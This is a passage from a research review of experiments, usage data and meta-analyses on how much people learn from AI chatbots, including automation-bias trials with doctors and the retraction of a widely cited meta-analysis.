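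The team randomly assigned 13 classes to four groups. One group could use ChatGPT with GPT-4o, one first played a short game that taught causal reasoning, one had both, and one had neither. The game taught students to spell out a chain of causes, explain why each link should hold, and say what would show it to be wrong.

Twenty master's students marked the answers on a five-point scale, with three marking each one. The researchers also interviewed a marketing professor, the shop's manager and an experienced alumnus, wrote down what each would recommend, and used a language model to measure how similar the answers were to those recommendations.

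| Compared with students who had neither | ChatGPT alone | Causal training alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mark out of 5 (2.09 with neither) | +0.86 | Slightly lower |
| Similarity to the three experts | Higher | No gain |
| Number of ideas | More than +0.5 SD | Smaller gain |
| Clear chain of reasoning | +0.45 SD | +0.15 SD |
| Explaining why an idea would work | No gain | +0.55 SD |
| Saying when an idea would fail | No gain | +0.85 SD |
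| Variety of ideas within an answer | Small gain | About +0.5 SD |
| Difference from other students' ideas | No gain | Clear gain |

ChatGPT users kept 0.36 points of their 0.86-point advantage after the team adjusted for writing style, the number and variety of ideas, and the quality of the reasoning, so their recommendations themselves were also better by the markers' standards.

Those standards favoured conventional answers. Students lost marks for explaining mechanisms, for saying when their ideas might fail and for straying from what everyone else proposed. Conventional marketing advice is common in a chatbot's training text, and the experts probably gave fairly standard advice too. An answer closer to an expert's here is therefore partly just closer to the usual answer, which would be less useful to a shop that had already tried it.

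Students who had both the training and ChatGPT produced ideas as varied as those of students who had only the training. Asirvatham and colleagues think this suggests that people keep using a skill they have learned even when they have a chatbot. The result is encouraging, but the students had learned the skill minutes earlier and the researchers had asked them to use it.

Nobody tested the students without ChatGPT. Asirvatham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the better recommendations reflect knowledge the students gained or "output they procured without acquiring anything". OpenAI writes more confidently in its summary that students "weren't simply handing over their assignments", although the experiment didn't measure how much of the thinking each student did. Two of the trial's twelve authors work at OpenAI, a third did so during the project, and a fourth was a paid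 contractor. The team registered its plans in advance, which limits how much anyone could have steered the result, and it reported the flat results on originality along with the higher marks.

### What is left when the assistant goes

In late 2025, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45 online for *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, a working paper from the Universidad Torcuato Di Tella in Buenos Aires. Participants counted as less educated if they had finished school but completed less than half of any further degree, and as more educated if they had gone beyond that.

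All participants replied to an email from a fictional boss about a struggling business, such as a cafeteria, by working out the cause from a short report and proposing a remedy. Some, chosen at random, had an assistant running GPT-4.1, with the report already loaded. Everyone then worked without the assistant to tell the boss, who hadn't yet read their reply, what the root of the problem was, and to answer two multiple-choice questions. The table gives average scores in standard deviations above the less educated group without AI.

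| | Less educated, no AI | More educated, no AI | Less educated, with AI | More educated, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering the email | 0 | 0.55 | 1.24 | 1.38 |
| Follow-up questions, unaided | 0 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

On the email, the assistant closed three-quarters of the gap between the two education groups and lifted the less educated well above more educated people working alone. On the follow-up questions, the less educated kept about a seventh of that gain (0.17 of 1.24). Their gap with the more educated shrank from 0.30 to 0.20, a change that chance could easily explain. The assistant did no harm here, unlike in the trial of programmers learning Trio. The small gain for the less educated is probably real, but it came entirely from the boss's question about the cause, which they had just spent several minutes discussing with the assistant. They did no better on the multiple-choice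 questions, and nobody tested them again later.

About 64% of the people who used the assistant pasted its text whole into their answer, and the less educated were ten percentage points more likely to do this. Both groups sent it about three messages. The more educated gave more specific instructions and more often mixed its text with their own.

A language model marked the answers, but two economics students who marked a tenth of them by hand gave very similar scores. A more important limit is that the task needed no special knowledge. Both groups were novices at running a cafeteria, and they differed in how much practice they had at reading, reasoning and writing, as did the history professor and the struggling thirteen-year-old.

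#### Consultants against data scientists

The best comparison with real specialists is in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues. In spring 2024 they gave data science tasks to consultants at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), most of whom had never done such work. Some consultants had GPT-4 and a short lesson in using it. The others had a lesson in using Google and the websites programmers rely on. Each consultant was given two of three tasks, with up to 90 minutes for each. The researchers had designed the tasks so that ChatGPT couldn't solve them by itself. Forty-four BCG data scientists did the tasks without AI to set the standard.

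In the coding task, consultants without ChatGPT scored 63 percentage points below the data scientists, while those with it scored 14 points below, a gap that could be due to chance. In the statistics task, ChatGPT cut the gap from 32 points to 12. In the third task, building a model to predict football results, it cut the gap only from 43 points to 26. Consultants who could already code came within five points of the data scientists on the first two tasks, so prior knowledge still helped.

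Everyone then answered technical questions related to the tasks, without ChatGPT. The consultants who had used it did no better than those who hadn't. Wiles and colleagues compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, which lets people lift more than their muscles could but leaves them no stronger when they take it off. The comparison suits the result, but the consultants who hadn't used ChatGPT didn't learn more either. They had spent up to three hours with Google and forums and produced much worse work.

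ChatGPT users were also worse afterward at predicting which problems it could solve, and they overestimated its abilities. Half of the 986 consultants who signed up never finished, though dropout rates were similar in both groups. Some of the researchers worked for BCG or OpenAI. The data scientists worked without AI, so the study shows novices with a chatbot approaching experts without one. Experts with a chatbot might have been much further ahead.

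### Where the gap stays open

In most workplace studies, weaker workers gain the most from AI, according to the review by Cruces and colleagues. In an earlier trial with 758 BCG consultants, those who started in the lower half improved by 43%, and those in the upper half by 17%. When a company gave 5,172 customer-support agents an AI assistant, new or less skilled agents resolved at least 30% more problems an hour, while the rate for the most experienced agents hardly changed.

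Other studies have found the opposite. When researchers gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser, those whose businesses were already doing well gained and the others did worse. A support agent gets a suggested reply to a customer's specific question, but a shopkeeper given ten sensible ideas has to choose the one that fits the shop. A chatbot may close the gap between novices and experts mainly when users don't have to choose among its suggestions.

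A study of designers fits that explanation. In *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing* (2025), designers used language models to find new ways of looking at a problem. Those who had done better on a quiz about the method produced 12.5% more novel results than the rest. The markers at Bocconi, by contrast, had rewarded the standard answer.

A third factor is how different a person's usual work is from the task. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The GenAI Wall Effect* at IG, a British financial technology company. According to Fortune (2026), they compared the company's web analysts, who regularly write articles for its website, with marketing specialists in related jobs and with data scientists and software developers whose work doesn't involve writing. They found a limit, the "wall" of the title, on how much a chatbot can help outsiders.

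### Knowing what to ask

A novice with a good chatbot has, in a sense, access to an expert, but still has to get useful help from it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, measured how much of that expertise people obtained. In 2024 the researchers gave 1,298 British adults short medical scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to say what they would do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and which conditions they were considering. Three groups used chatbots, one running GPT-4o, one Llama 3 and one Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

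When given the scenarios directly, the three models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming one, or a little under half of cases. The two groups were about equally accurate in choosing what to do next, and most people in both chose wrongly.

Much of the models' knowledge didn't reach people's answers, for two reasons. First, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, mostly, it seems, because users hadn't told them enough. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message left out information the chatbot needed, and the person added more later in only seven of those. Second, even when the right condition had come up, people often left it out of their answer. The chatbots suggested about two conditions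 per conversation, and 34% of these were right. Of the conditions people finally listed, 39% were right, which is hardly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

Both failures come from not knowing the subject. A doctor asks whether the headache came on suddenly because the answer separates a migraine from bleeding around the brain, but a layperson may not think it worth mentioning. Some participants asked about their own guess, as in "Could this be related to stress?", which steered the answer towards stress. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and one was told to lie down in a dark room while the other was rightly told to get emergency care. In a review of earlier work, *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) reports that beginners in machine learning also struggle to ask good questions, pick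 out the relevant parts of the reply and check them.

Something similar probably happens to people learning a subject. Someone who asks a chatbot whether the Roman republic fell because of Caesar will hear a lot about Caesar, and may never learn that land, debt and the army's loyalty also contributed. A textbook's author has already decided what a beginner needs to know, much as a doctor decides what to ask.

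The result is limited because the participants were healthy people paid £2.25 to read from a script, and someone with a real headache would know and care more about it. The models are also two years old. A chatbot that asked about the missing symptoms would fix the first failure, and newer ones may ask more often. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, so much of the loss comes from how people use chatbots. Expertise doesn't fully solve this either. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one, and both did worse than the model alone.

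#### Novices in a laboratory

Melumad and Yun only had people write about gardening, whereas *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested people on practical work. For eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, attempted a series of biology procedures without a teacher. Everyone had four hours of training in using large language models beforehand and could use the internet during the study. Half, chosen at random, could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

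Of the participants with chatbots, 5.2% completed the main sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Only nine participants completed it, so the trial could have detected only a very large difference. When the researchers pooled results from all the separate tasks, they estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, but there may be none. The same generation of models had outscored experts on written biology tests.

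Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because manual work is easier to copy from a video than from a paragraph. Over the eight weeks, people without chatbots became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped them, while people with chatbots became less convinced that chatbots helped. The Middlebury students who studied without ChatGPT had also overestimated how much it would help.

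### Doctors and planted errors

Novices may fail to get good answers from a chatbot, but experts should at least be able to reject bad ones. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a test of this with 44 doctors in Pakistan in summer 2025. Automation bias is a tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it properly. The doctors had all completed 20 hours of training in how language models work, how to prompt them and how to judge their output.

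Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could choose whether to look at GPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors in each group looked at the recommendations. Three other doctors scored the participants' reasoning without knowing which group was which.

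| | Sound recommendations | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These doctors knew the subject and had recently studied this risk, but the errors still hurt their performance considerably. However, the trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it doesn't show that doctors would have done better alone. Some of the difference between the groups may have come from good advice helping the first group, as well as bad advice harming the second.

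*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial of a remedy. In it, 72 doctors with similar training worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations again contained errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy on standard tests and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on how accurate three other language models rated it. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The lights flagged particular answers, so they may help more than the constant hedging in Li's experiments, although the accuracy figures may account for some of the gain.

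Medical students fall between novices and doctors. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, had 185 second-year students rank the possible diagnoses for a case, consult a chatbot and rank them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, fell for 26 and stayed the same for the other 94. Students with the weakest initial rankings improved most, but weak first attempts tend to improve on a second try anyway, and no group tried again without the chatbot. Students whose rankings got worse rated the chatbot as highly influential, just as the improvers did, so they could tell that it had changed their minds but apparently not whether their rankings had improved.

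Experts can also err by rejecting good advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reviews studies in which novices followed poor recommendations too readily and experts discounted sound ones. Experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, and some made wrong diagnoses as a result. Professional forecasters relied on an algorithm less than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Much of this research concerns older decision-support systems, which gave a verdict without a fluent explanation. Experts may be less resistant to a chatbot's arguments.

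### Programmers on the same kind of work

Findings are mixed on whether programming experience helps people use AI. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) cites one study that found a clear benefit, one that found none and one in which AI hindered experts. The evidence on how experts and novices work is more consistent. Experts break a problem into parts, inspect the data and verify the assumptions behind the code. Novices do less of this and are more likely to fall into "rabbit holes", repeatedly rewording a request without getting closer to a solution.

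According to research reviewed in *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), beginners may also assume that a program is correct because it runs. Developers at every level of experience know that AI-written code is risky, but this doesn't consistently lead them to check it more carefully, even when they have the experience to do so.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides the largest body of evidence, covering about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude Code is a programming agent that edits files and runs commands itself, so it does far more of the work than an ordinary chatbot. Anthropic had Claude read each session and rate how much the person seemed to know about the task. An accountant who had never used Python but could say exactly which rules a script must enforce would count as an expert.

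Sessions by apparent novices ended in verified success, such as working tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users at intermediate level or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices recovered to a verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. People in software jobs did only slightly better overall than people in other jobs, 30% against 26%, so understanding the problem seems to matter more than being able to code.

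These figures come from ordinary use and from recent models, which is rare in this field. But one model judged both the person's expertise and the outcome, and someone whose session is going well may sound more expert. Anthropic reduced this problem by comparing sessions of the same kind, value and month, but that can't remove it. The company also sells the product, and it looked at what people produced without testing what they learned.

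### How much expertise protects

Expertise partly protects people from a chatbot's errors. Li's study of statistics learners and the study of Pakistani doctors can be compared because both tested a chatbot with planted errors against an accurate one. The errors cut the learners' practice scores by more than half. The doctors' scores fell by 14 points across six cases. If the whole drop came from the three cases with errors, their scores on those cases fell by about a third, from 85% to roughly 57%. This comparison gives only a rough idea of how much expertise helps, because the tasks and scoring were different and nearly a third of the doctors never consulted ChatGPT. The radiology studies, which compared novices and experts directly, also found that novices were easier to mislead.

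A little knowledge may bring most of the benefit of expertise. In the Claude Code sessions, most of the difference in success was between novices and people with an intermediate grasp of the task, and full expertise added little more. If that holds for learning too, someone who reads an introductory chapter on bonds before opening a chatbot would be much better placed than someone who reads nothing, because they would know which details to mention and would notice if the chatbot got the direction of a price change wrong.

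Knowing the subject protects people much less when they have a chatbot do the work for them. The Chinese pupils with the best marks lost more than the weakest ones after they started using chatbots, and the programmers with an assistant learned less about Trio despite their years of writing Python. The SAT results at Middlebury suggest that strong general skills help people learn from a chatbot's explanations, but those students were trying to learn.

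## Surveys and usage records

In most experiments on learning with chatbots, researchers choose the subject and set the time. Surveys and chatbot companies' usage records cover what people do without an assigned task.

### How many people learn this way

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. About half (49%) used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits* (2026). The comparison is rough because the 2024 question was worded differently and went only to people who had heard at least a little about chatbots (Pew Research Center, *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*, 2026). The most common purpose was searching for information, at 42% of employed adults according to EMARKETER.

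ChatGPT alone now has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to the Chinese news site DoNews, which cites Bloomberg. The most detailed study of what people type into it, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), covers the period up to July 2025, when about a tenth of the world's adults used it. OpenAI's economists did most of the research, which used a language model to sort messages by topic. OpenAI says the study drew on 1.5 million conversations. More than 70% of messages were unrelated to work.

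Tutoring and teaching made up 10.2% of messages, or more than 260 million a day. This probably understates learning, because another 21.3% of messages sought information, and a question about why the Roman republic fell could be counted in either group. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that more than 300 million people a week used ChatGPT to learn something new, according to Blockchain News' *Latest Analysis* (2026). That was about a third of the 900 million weekly users that CTV News reports for late that month, but it could include people looking up a recipe.

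In November 2025, 46% of conversations on Claude's website were for work, 35% were personal and 19% were for coursework, according to *Anthropic Economic Index*, an interactive view of Anthropic's data. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) also classified conversations by what they produced, and explanations were the most common, at 17%. Among personal conversations, 25% produced an explanation and only 6% a document. In coursework, explanations and documents were about equally common, at 20% and 21%.

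### Quizzes and finished work

Willingham's view of human nature implies that students would ask for plenty of finished work and few quizzes. OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (2026) counts up to 70 million conversations a week in which people test themselves, but with more than a billion users, that is at most seven a week for every hundred people. The learner made an attempt in 58% of these conversations and asked for practice in 51%. Those shares cover only conversations OpenAI had already classed as self-testing, so they don't measure how common the habits are among everyone who studies with ChatGPT.

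Americans send ChatGPT more than 460 million messages a week about classwork and homework at the peak of the school year, and more than 180 million a week in summer. OpenAI says it hasn't established how many of these are for practice and how many are for quick answers. Anthropic tried to separate the two in a 2025 report on about 575,000 academic conversations with students, according to Tulane University's *How Students Actually Use AI, When No One Is Watching*. Anthropic classed about 47% as "direct", meaning the student wanted an answer or a piece of text with little back-and-forth. Some of those students were outsourcing their work, but the category would also include a student who only asks what a word means.

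Most people don't seem to tell a chatbot how to teach them. Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 Claude conversations from one week in January and found that users said how they wanted Claude to interact with them in 30% of them. The sample left out one-question exchanges, where the share is presumably lower.

### What the records leave out

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, breaks ChatGPT use down by country, subscription plan, self-reported age and the gender that a first name suggests, none of which shows what a user already knew about a subject. A beginner, an economics teacher looking for a fresh explanation and an analyst checking a sentence in a memo could all send the same message asking why bond prices fall when interest rates rise. The data also exclude accounts that schools and universities provide, so they understate educational use,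 as OpenAI acknowledges in *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026).

Reading level is the closest measure in published records of what a user already knows about a subject. Anthropic estimated how many years of education a person would need to understand each prompt and each reply, and found that replies required about one more year on average. But a prompt's reading level can differ from its writer's knowledge of the subject, since a professor in a hurry may write a very simple prompt and a fluent writer may know nothing about bonds.

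The records also end when the conversation does. A user who types "thanks, that makes sense" may understand the explanation or may only feel that they do (the fluency illusion). One who stops asking may have learned enough, given up or turned to another source. OpenAI is building a set of measures to link use to learners' outcomes, including persistence and motivation, and plans to use it in large studies. Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026) quotes the company's view that what matters is whether gains "remain durable", which no usage figure published so far can show.

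### Whether chatbot users still open other sources

In one of Melumad and Yun's experiments, only about a quarter of participants clicked any of the links beside ChatGPT's answers. Browsing records may seem to contradict this. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) followed 4,394 Americans in a commercial browsing panel who started using chatbots between August 2023 and January 2024. They compared these people with others who had not yet started, using a form of difference-in-differences. After starting, users visited more different websites each week, and the increase shrank over the next twelve weeks but did not disappear. Their search engine use rose briefly and then declined.

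The team recruited 226 people who let a browser extension record the pages they opened, starting in May 2025. The team divided their browsing into sessions, each ending after half an hour of inactivity. The table describes the sessions of participants who used chatbots.

| Tools used in the session | Average number of websites | Sessions with over half of page views on one site | Websites compared with search only, at equal session length |
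|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine only | 17.1 | 32% | |
| Search engine and chatbot | 20.8 | About 44% | 2.1 to 2.3 more |
| Chatbot only | About 6 | About 60% | No clear difference |

Chatbot-only sessions look narrow mostly because they are short. They are also rare, since sessions with any chatbot use made up only about 8% of these users' browsing. Chatbots have not replaced the rest of the web for most people. But when a session moved for good between a search engine and a chatbot, it moved to the chatbot 60% of the time, so people often finish there. They use it for something close to learning. People sought information in about two-thirds of the conversations, and in some 60% of those they asked for an explanation or a concept, compared with 4% for a simple fact.

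These counts can't show that anyone checked an answer. The typical search session lasted nearly two hours and could have included websites about anything. Someone who asks ChatGPT about carbon capture and then shops for shoes has visited other sites without checking the explanation. Gholami and colleagues also point out that people may turn to chatbots for harder tasks, which need more sources anyway. Their 226 participants were Windows users who shopped online and mostly came through Facebook advertisements. The experiment and the records are therefore compatible, since people still use the web for many things but few use it to check what the chatbot has just told them.

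### How well people judge what they know

The trials in Turkey and at Middlebury gave conflicting results on whether chatbot users overrate their own learning. In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler judgement, people's estimates of their own test scores. They gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law-school entrance test and let them use a 2024 version of ChatGPT. Participants got about three more problems right than earlier test-takers who had worked alone, but they overestimated their scores by about four. A second study with 452 people found the same pattern.

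People who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their scores less accurately, so familiarity with the technology did not fix the problem. The first study had no group of its own working without ChatGPT, and people overrate themselves without chatbots too, so it can't show how much of the error ChatGPT caused. It also measured how well people performed with ChatGPT's help. Still, a learner who overrates a practice score by four marks in 20 has a poor basis for deciding when to stop studying.

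Users seem to judge a chatbot's work less critically when it looks finished. In the 9,830 Claude conversations Anthropic studied, users were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check a fact and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning when it had produced something finished, such as a document or a program. These users had given more careful instructions beforehand, so they weren't simply less engaged. Some may have tested the program or checked the document elsewhere, which the records wouldn't show. Users who kept refining the work over several exchanges were 5.6 times as likely to question the reasoning, though longer conversations also offer more chances to do so.

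#### Medical answers

Laypeople's trust in chatbots is best documented for health, where few of them can check the answers. Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, reports that Americans ask chatbots to help them diagnose themselves and to explain what a doctor has told them, including lab results. Nearly all who do so find the information helpful. But in Bean's experiment, British adults using a chatbot named a relevant condition less often than people using their usual sources. A person can find an answer helpful because it is clear and calm and still misidentify their illness.

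In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 300 people answers to medical questions, some by doctors on an online health service and some by a language model. Physicians had sorted the model's answers into more and less accurate ones. Participants couldn't reliably tell the model's answers from the doctors', and they rated even the less accurate ones about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers. Many said they would follow the advice. The model was several generations older than those of late 2026, so the same trust would now be misplaced less often. But participants judged from the text alone, and newer models write just as fluently when they are wrong.

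OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that adult users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first. They would probably not do that if they kept catching the chatbot in serious mistakes. But the message counts don't show whether its answers are good enough for what users ask or whether users are missing the errors.

### Adults who teach themselves

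A general-purpose chatbot matters most for adults who pick a subject and study it alone, outside any course, but there is almost no direct evidence on what they learn. No published trial appears to have let such people choose their own subject and then tested them weeks later without help.

According to usage figures, personal conversations with chatbots produce explanations so often that many people must be learning from them. Highly educated people do this too. Teaching staff at Northeastern University in Boston said they spent an average of 29% of their time with AI on their own learning, according to Anthropic's report on educators, quoted by Price (2025) in *Just Released*. Anthropic couldn't study this in its own records, partly because it had trouble telling teachers from students.

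The nearest trials fall short because Melumad and Yun gave no test, the biology novices followed set procedures, and the Middlebury learners were undergraduates in a supervised room. A better trial would recruit adults as they start on something they already want to learn, such as investing or a family member's illness, and first quiz them on what they already know. After a month or more, it would test them without help, including on common misconceptions, to distinguish false beliefs from gaps in knowledge. It would also record how long people studied and how many gave up, since much of a chatbot's benefit could come from keeping people studying.

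A control group is hard to form because half of American adults already use chatbots and researchers can't take them away. Researchers could pay people not to use them, as economists once paid Facebook users to stay off the site for four weeks. If everyone complied, a trial would need about 390 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 SD. It would be cheaper to encourage a random half of participants to use a chatbot and leave the other half alone, but encouragement changes few people's behaviour. The emails in the Chilean econometrics course raised use by 11 percentage points. With the same response here, the difference between the groups would be only 11% of 0.2 SD, or 0.022 SD, and the trial would need about 32,000 people per group. A university would struggle to recruit that many, but a company with a billion weekly users could do so by offering a random sample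 of them a short quiz a month after they had asked about a subject.

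## Reviews that pool the studies

No trial has been large enough to show what adults learn from a chatbot on their own, and most trials with students are small too. A *meta-analysis* combines many small trials of the same question into one estimate. Reviewers convert each result into standard deviations (SD) so that they can compare different tests, then take an average in which larger trials usually count for more. Suppose a trial with 800 pupils finds a gain of 0.10 SD and one with 100 pupils finds 0.60 SD. Weighting them by size gives an average of about 0.16 SD. If the reviewers expect the true effect to differ between classrooms, they weight the trials more evenly, which moves the result towards the simple average of 0.35 SD. They usually report the result as Hedges' *g*, the effect in SDs with a slight correction for small samples.

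### Averaging unlike things

Averaging trials reduces the role of chance, but the average is useful only if the trials measured the same thing. Contractor and Reyes describe a 2023 trial in which 69 learners aged 10 to 17 learned Python, some of them with Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code. While Codex was available, its users were 1.67 SD ahead of the others. On a test without it immediately afterwards, they were 0.05 SD behind. A reviewer who counted both results as "performance" and averaged them would report a gain of 0.81 SD, although the children with Codex had learned no more than the others.

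Pooling different kinds of chatbot causes a similar problem. In another trial they describe, 95 undergraduates reviewed construction engineering. Compared with students who used lecture slides, those who used an AI assistant with a set method for prompting it scored 0.86 SD higher on an unaided test, and those who used it without the method scored 0.09 SD higher. The average of the two, about 0.48 SD, would badly mislead someone about to use an ordinary chatbot.

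### The meta-analysis by Wang and Fan

In May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University published a meta-analysis of 51 studies in *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*. They reported that ChatGPT raised learning performance by 0.867 SD, and raised both higher-order thinking and students' perceptions of their learning by about 0.46 SD. The gain in performance would move a student from the middle of a group to about the 81st percentile. It is three times the average effect that Nickow and colleagues found for human tutoring. Wang and Fan recommended using ChatGPT broadly across grade levels. Other researchers had cited the paper more than 500 times by July 2026, according to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026).

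*Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT* reports numerous mistakes in the figures that Wang and Fan took from the original studies, along with inconsistent reporting and problems in the analysis. The critics corresponded with Wang and Fan for two weeks without resolving these, and asked the journal to consider a retraction.

Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026), in *Color Me Confounded*, examined each of the 51 studies. They found a duplicate, a retracted study, a study that didn't compare a ChatGPT group with a control group, and a paper that was itself a meta-analysis. In two more, the researchers used ChatGPT to prepare the materials, but the students never used it. Of the 46 remaining comparisons, 36 measured learning directly. Eight of those measured assisted performance, because the ChatGPT group could use ChatGPT during the final test.

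The control groups also tended to get less help of any kind. In 17 of the 46 comparisons, the two groups studied by clearly different methods, and in 16 of those the difference in method favoured the ChatGPT group, which might get feedback that the control group didn't. In another 25, the published description was too vague for Lawson's team to tell. This is a serious objection to the claim that ChatGPT teaches better than other methods. It matters less to someone at home who would otherwise get no feedback and may not care whether the benefit comes from ChatGPT or from feedback in general.

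The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026. In its notice, quoted by Government Technology, the journal said that discrepancies in the meta-analysis "undermine the confidence the editor can place in the validity of the analysis". The publisher said that Wang and Fan had not responded to its correspondence about the retraction, according to TechSpot's *Major ChatGPT education study retracted after flaws found*. Ben Williamson, an education researcher at Edinburgh, thought a meta-analysis was premature only two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Ben Williamson reflects on Springer Nature retracted paper on ChatGPT in education* (2026).

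The retraction doesn't show that ChatGPT fails to help, since the underlying studies still exist. Of the 28 comparisons that tested students without ChatGPT, 18 favoured the ChatGPT group and one favoured the control group. But Lawson and colleagues could confirm in only two of the 18 that both groups had equivalent teaching, practice and study time.

A similar meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues, which found a gain of 0.70 SD across 62 studies, has much the same weaknesses. In seven of the 48 comparisons that measured learning directly, students could use ChatGPT in the final test. *ChatGPT in Education*, a critique by Joshua Weidlich and colleagues, checked a sample of the meta-analysis's studies for a clear account of what the ChatGPT group did, a clear account of what the control group did, and a valid test of learning. Only a small minority had all three. Weidlich also worked on the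 audit with Lawson, so the two critiques are not fully independent.

### Studies that nobody publishes

Even a careful review of published studies can overstate an effect because of *publication bias*, the tendency for studies with favourable results to be published more often than others. Suppose a chatbot has no effect, and 1,000 teams each test it on 60 students, half of whom use the chatbot. By chance, about 25 teams will find a statistically significant gain, averaging about 0.6 SD. If journals publish only those 25 studies, a meta-analysis will show a gain of about that size even though the chatbot has no effect.

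Publication bias leaves detectable patterns. A small trial needs a large effect to reach significance, so if disappointing results go unpublished, small trials will show bigger gains than large ones. There will also be unusually few results that just miss significance. Statistical models use these patterns to estimate what the average would be if every study had been published. *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* applies such a correction to Wang and Fan's data. All three effects shrink greatly, and the evidence for any benefit disappears.

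*Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, by František Bartoš and colleagues, is the broadest correction so far, covering 1,840 effects from 67 meta-analyses. After adjustment, the average gain was 0.196 SD (95% interval 0.000 to 0.323), about a third of the unadjusted figure. Results varied so widely that a new study's effect would be expected to fall anywhere from −1.52 to 1.91 SD. If effects follow a bell curve with that spread, about four in ten would be negative. Real differences between classrooms can hardly explain all of this variation, since 1.9 SD is close to the gain Bloom claimed for his tutored pupils. Errors in the data and very different kinds of tests probably explain some of it.

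The 67 meta-analyses cover AI in general and include some studies from before ChatGPT, so the corrected average is only indirect evidence about today's chatbots. Bartoš and colleagues found no substantial difference between studies published before and after 2023, and they found no type of use that consistently helped.

Some reviews of single subjects find no evidence of publication bias. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and Reinhold, 2026) is a meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics, updated every two months. Its fifth version pools 34 studies and reports a gain of 0.57 SD (95% interval 0.36 to 0.79), with no evidence of bias. The review covers many kinds of teaching with AI, and the effect depends on how the AI was built into the teaching, so a pupil working alone with ChatGPT shouldn't expect as large a gain.

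In programming, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) separates productivity from learning, which avoids the Codex problem. The reviewers recalculated the learning effect leaving out one study at a time and got between 0.06 and 0.21 SD. They too found no sign of missing studies, though the usual tests often fail to detect bias when there are few studies. By contrast, *Transforming Learning or Empty Promise?* combines test scores, grades and grade averages from 52 studies and reports an effect of 1.193 SD, about six times the corrected average across all subjects.

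### Trials that tested students without AI

To put their own result in context, Contractor and Reyes used stricter criteria, accepting only randomised experiments with at least 50 students, a control group without AI, and a test that students took without help. Thirteen experiments qualified and provided 22 estimates, from −0.19 to 0.86 SD. With four more estimates from their own trial, the average was 0.18 SD. They cite a lower median, 0.10 SD, for 747 trials of educational programmes of all kinds, but short tests on freshly studied material tend to produce larger effects.

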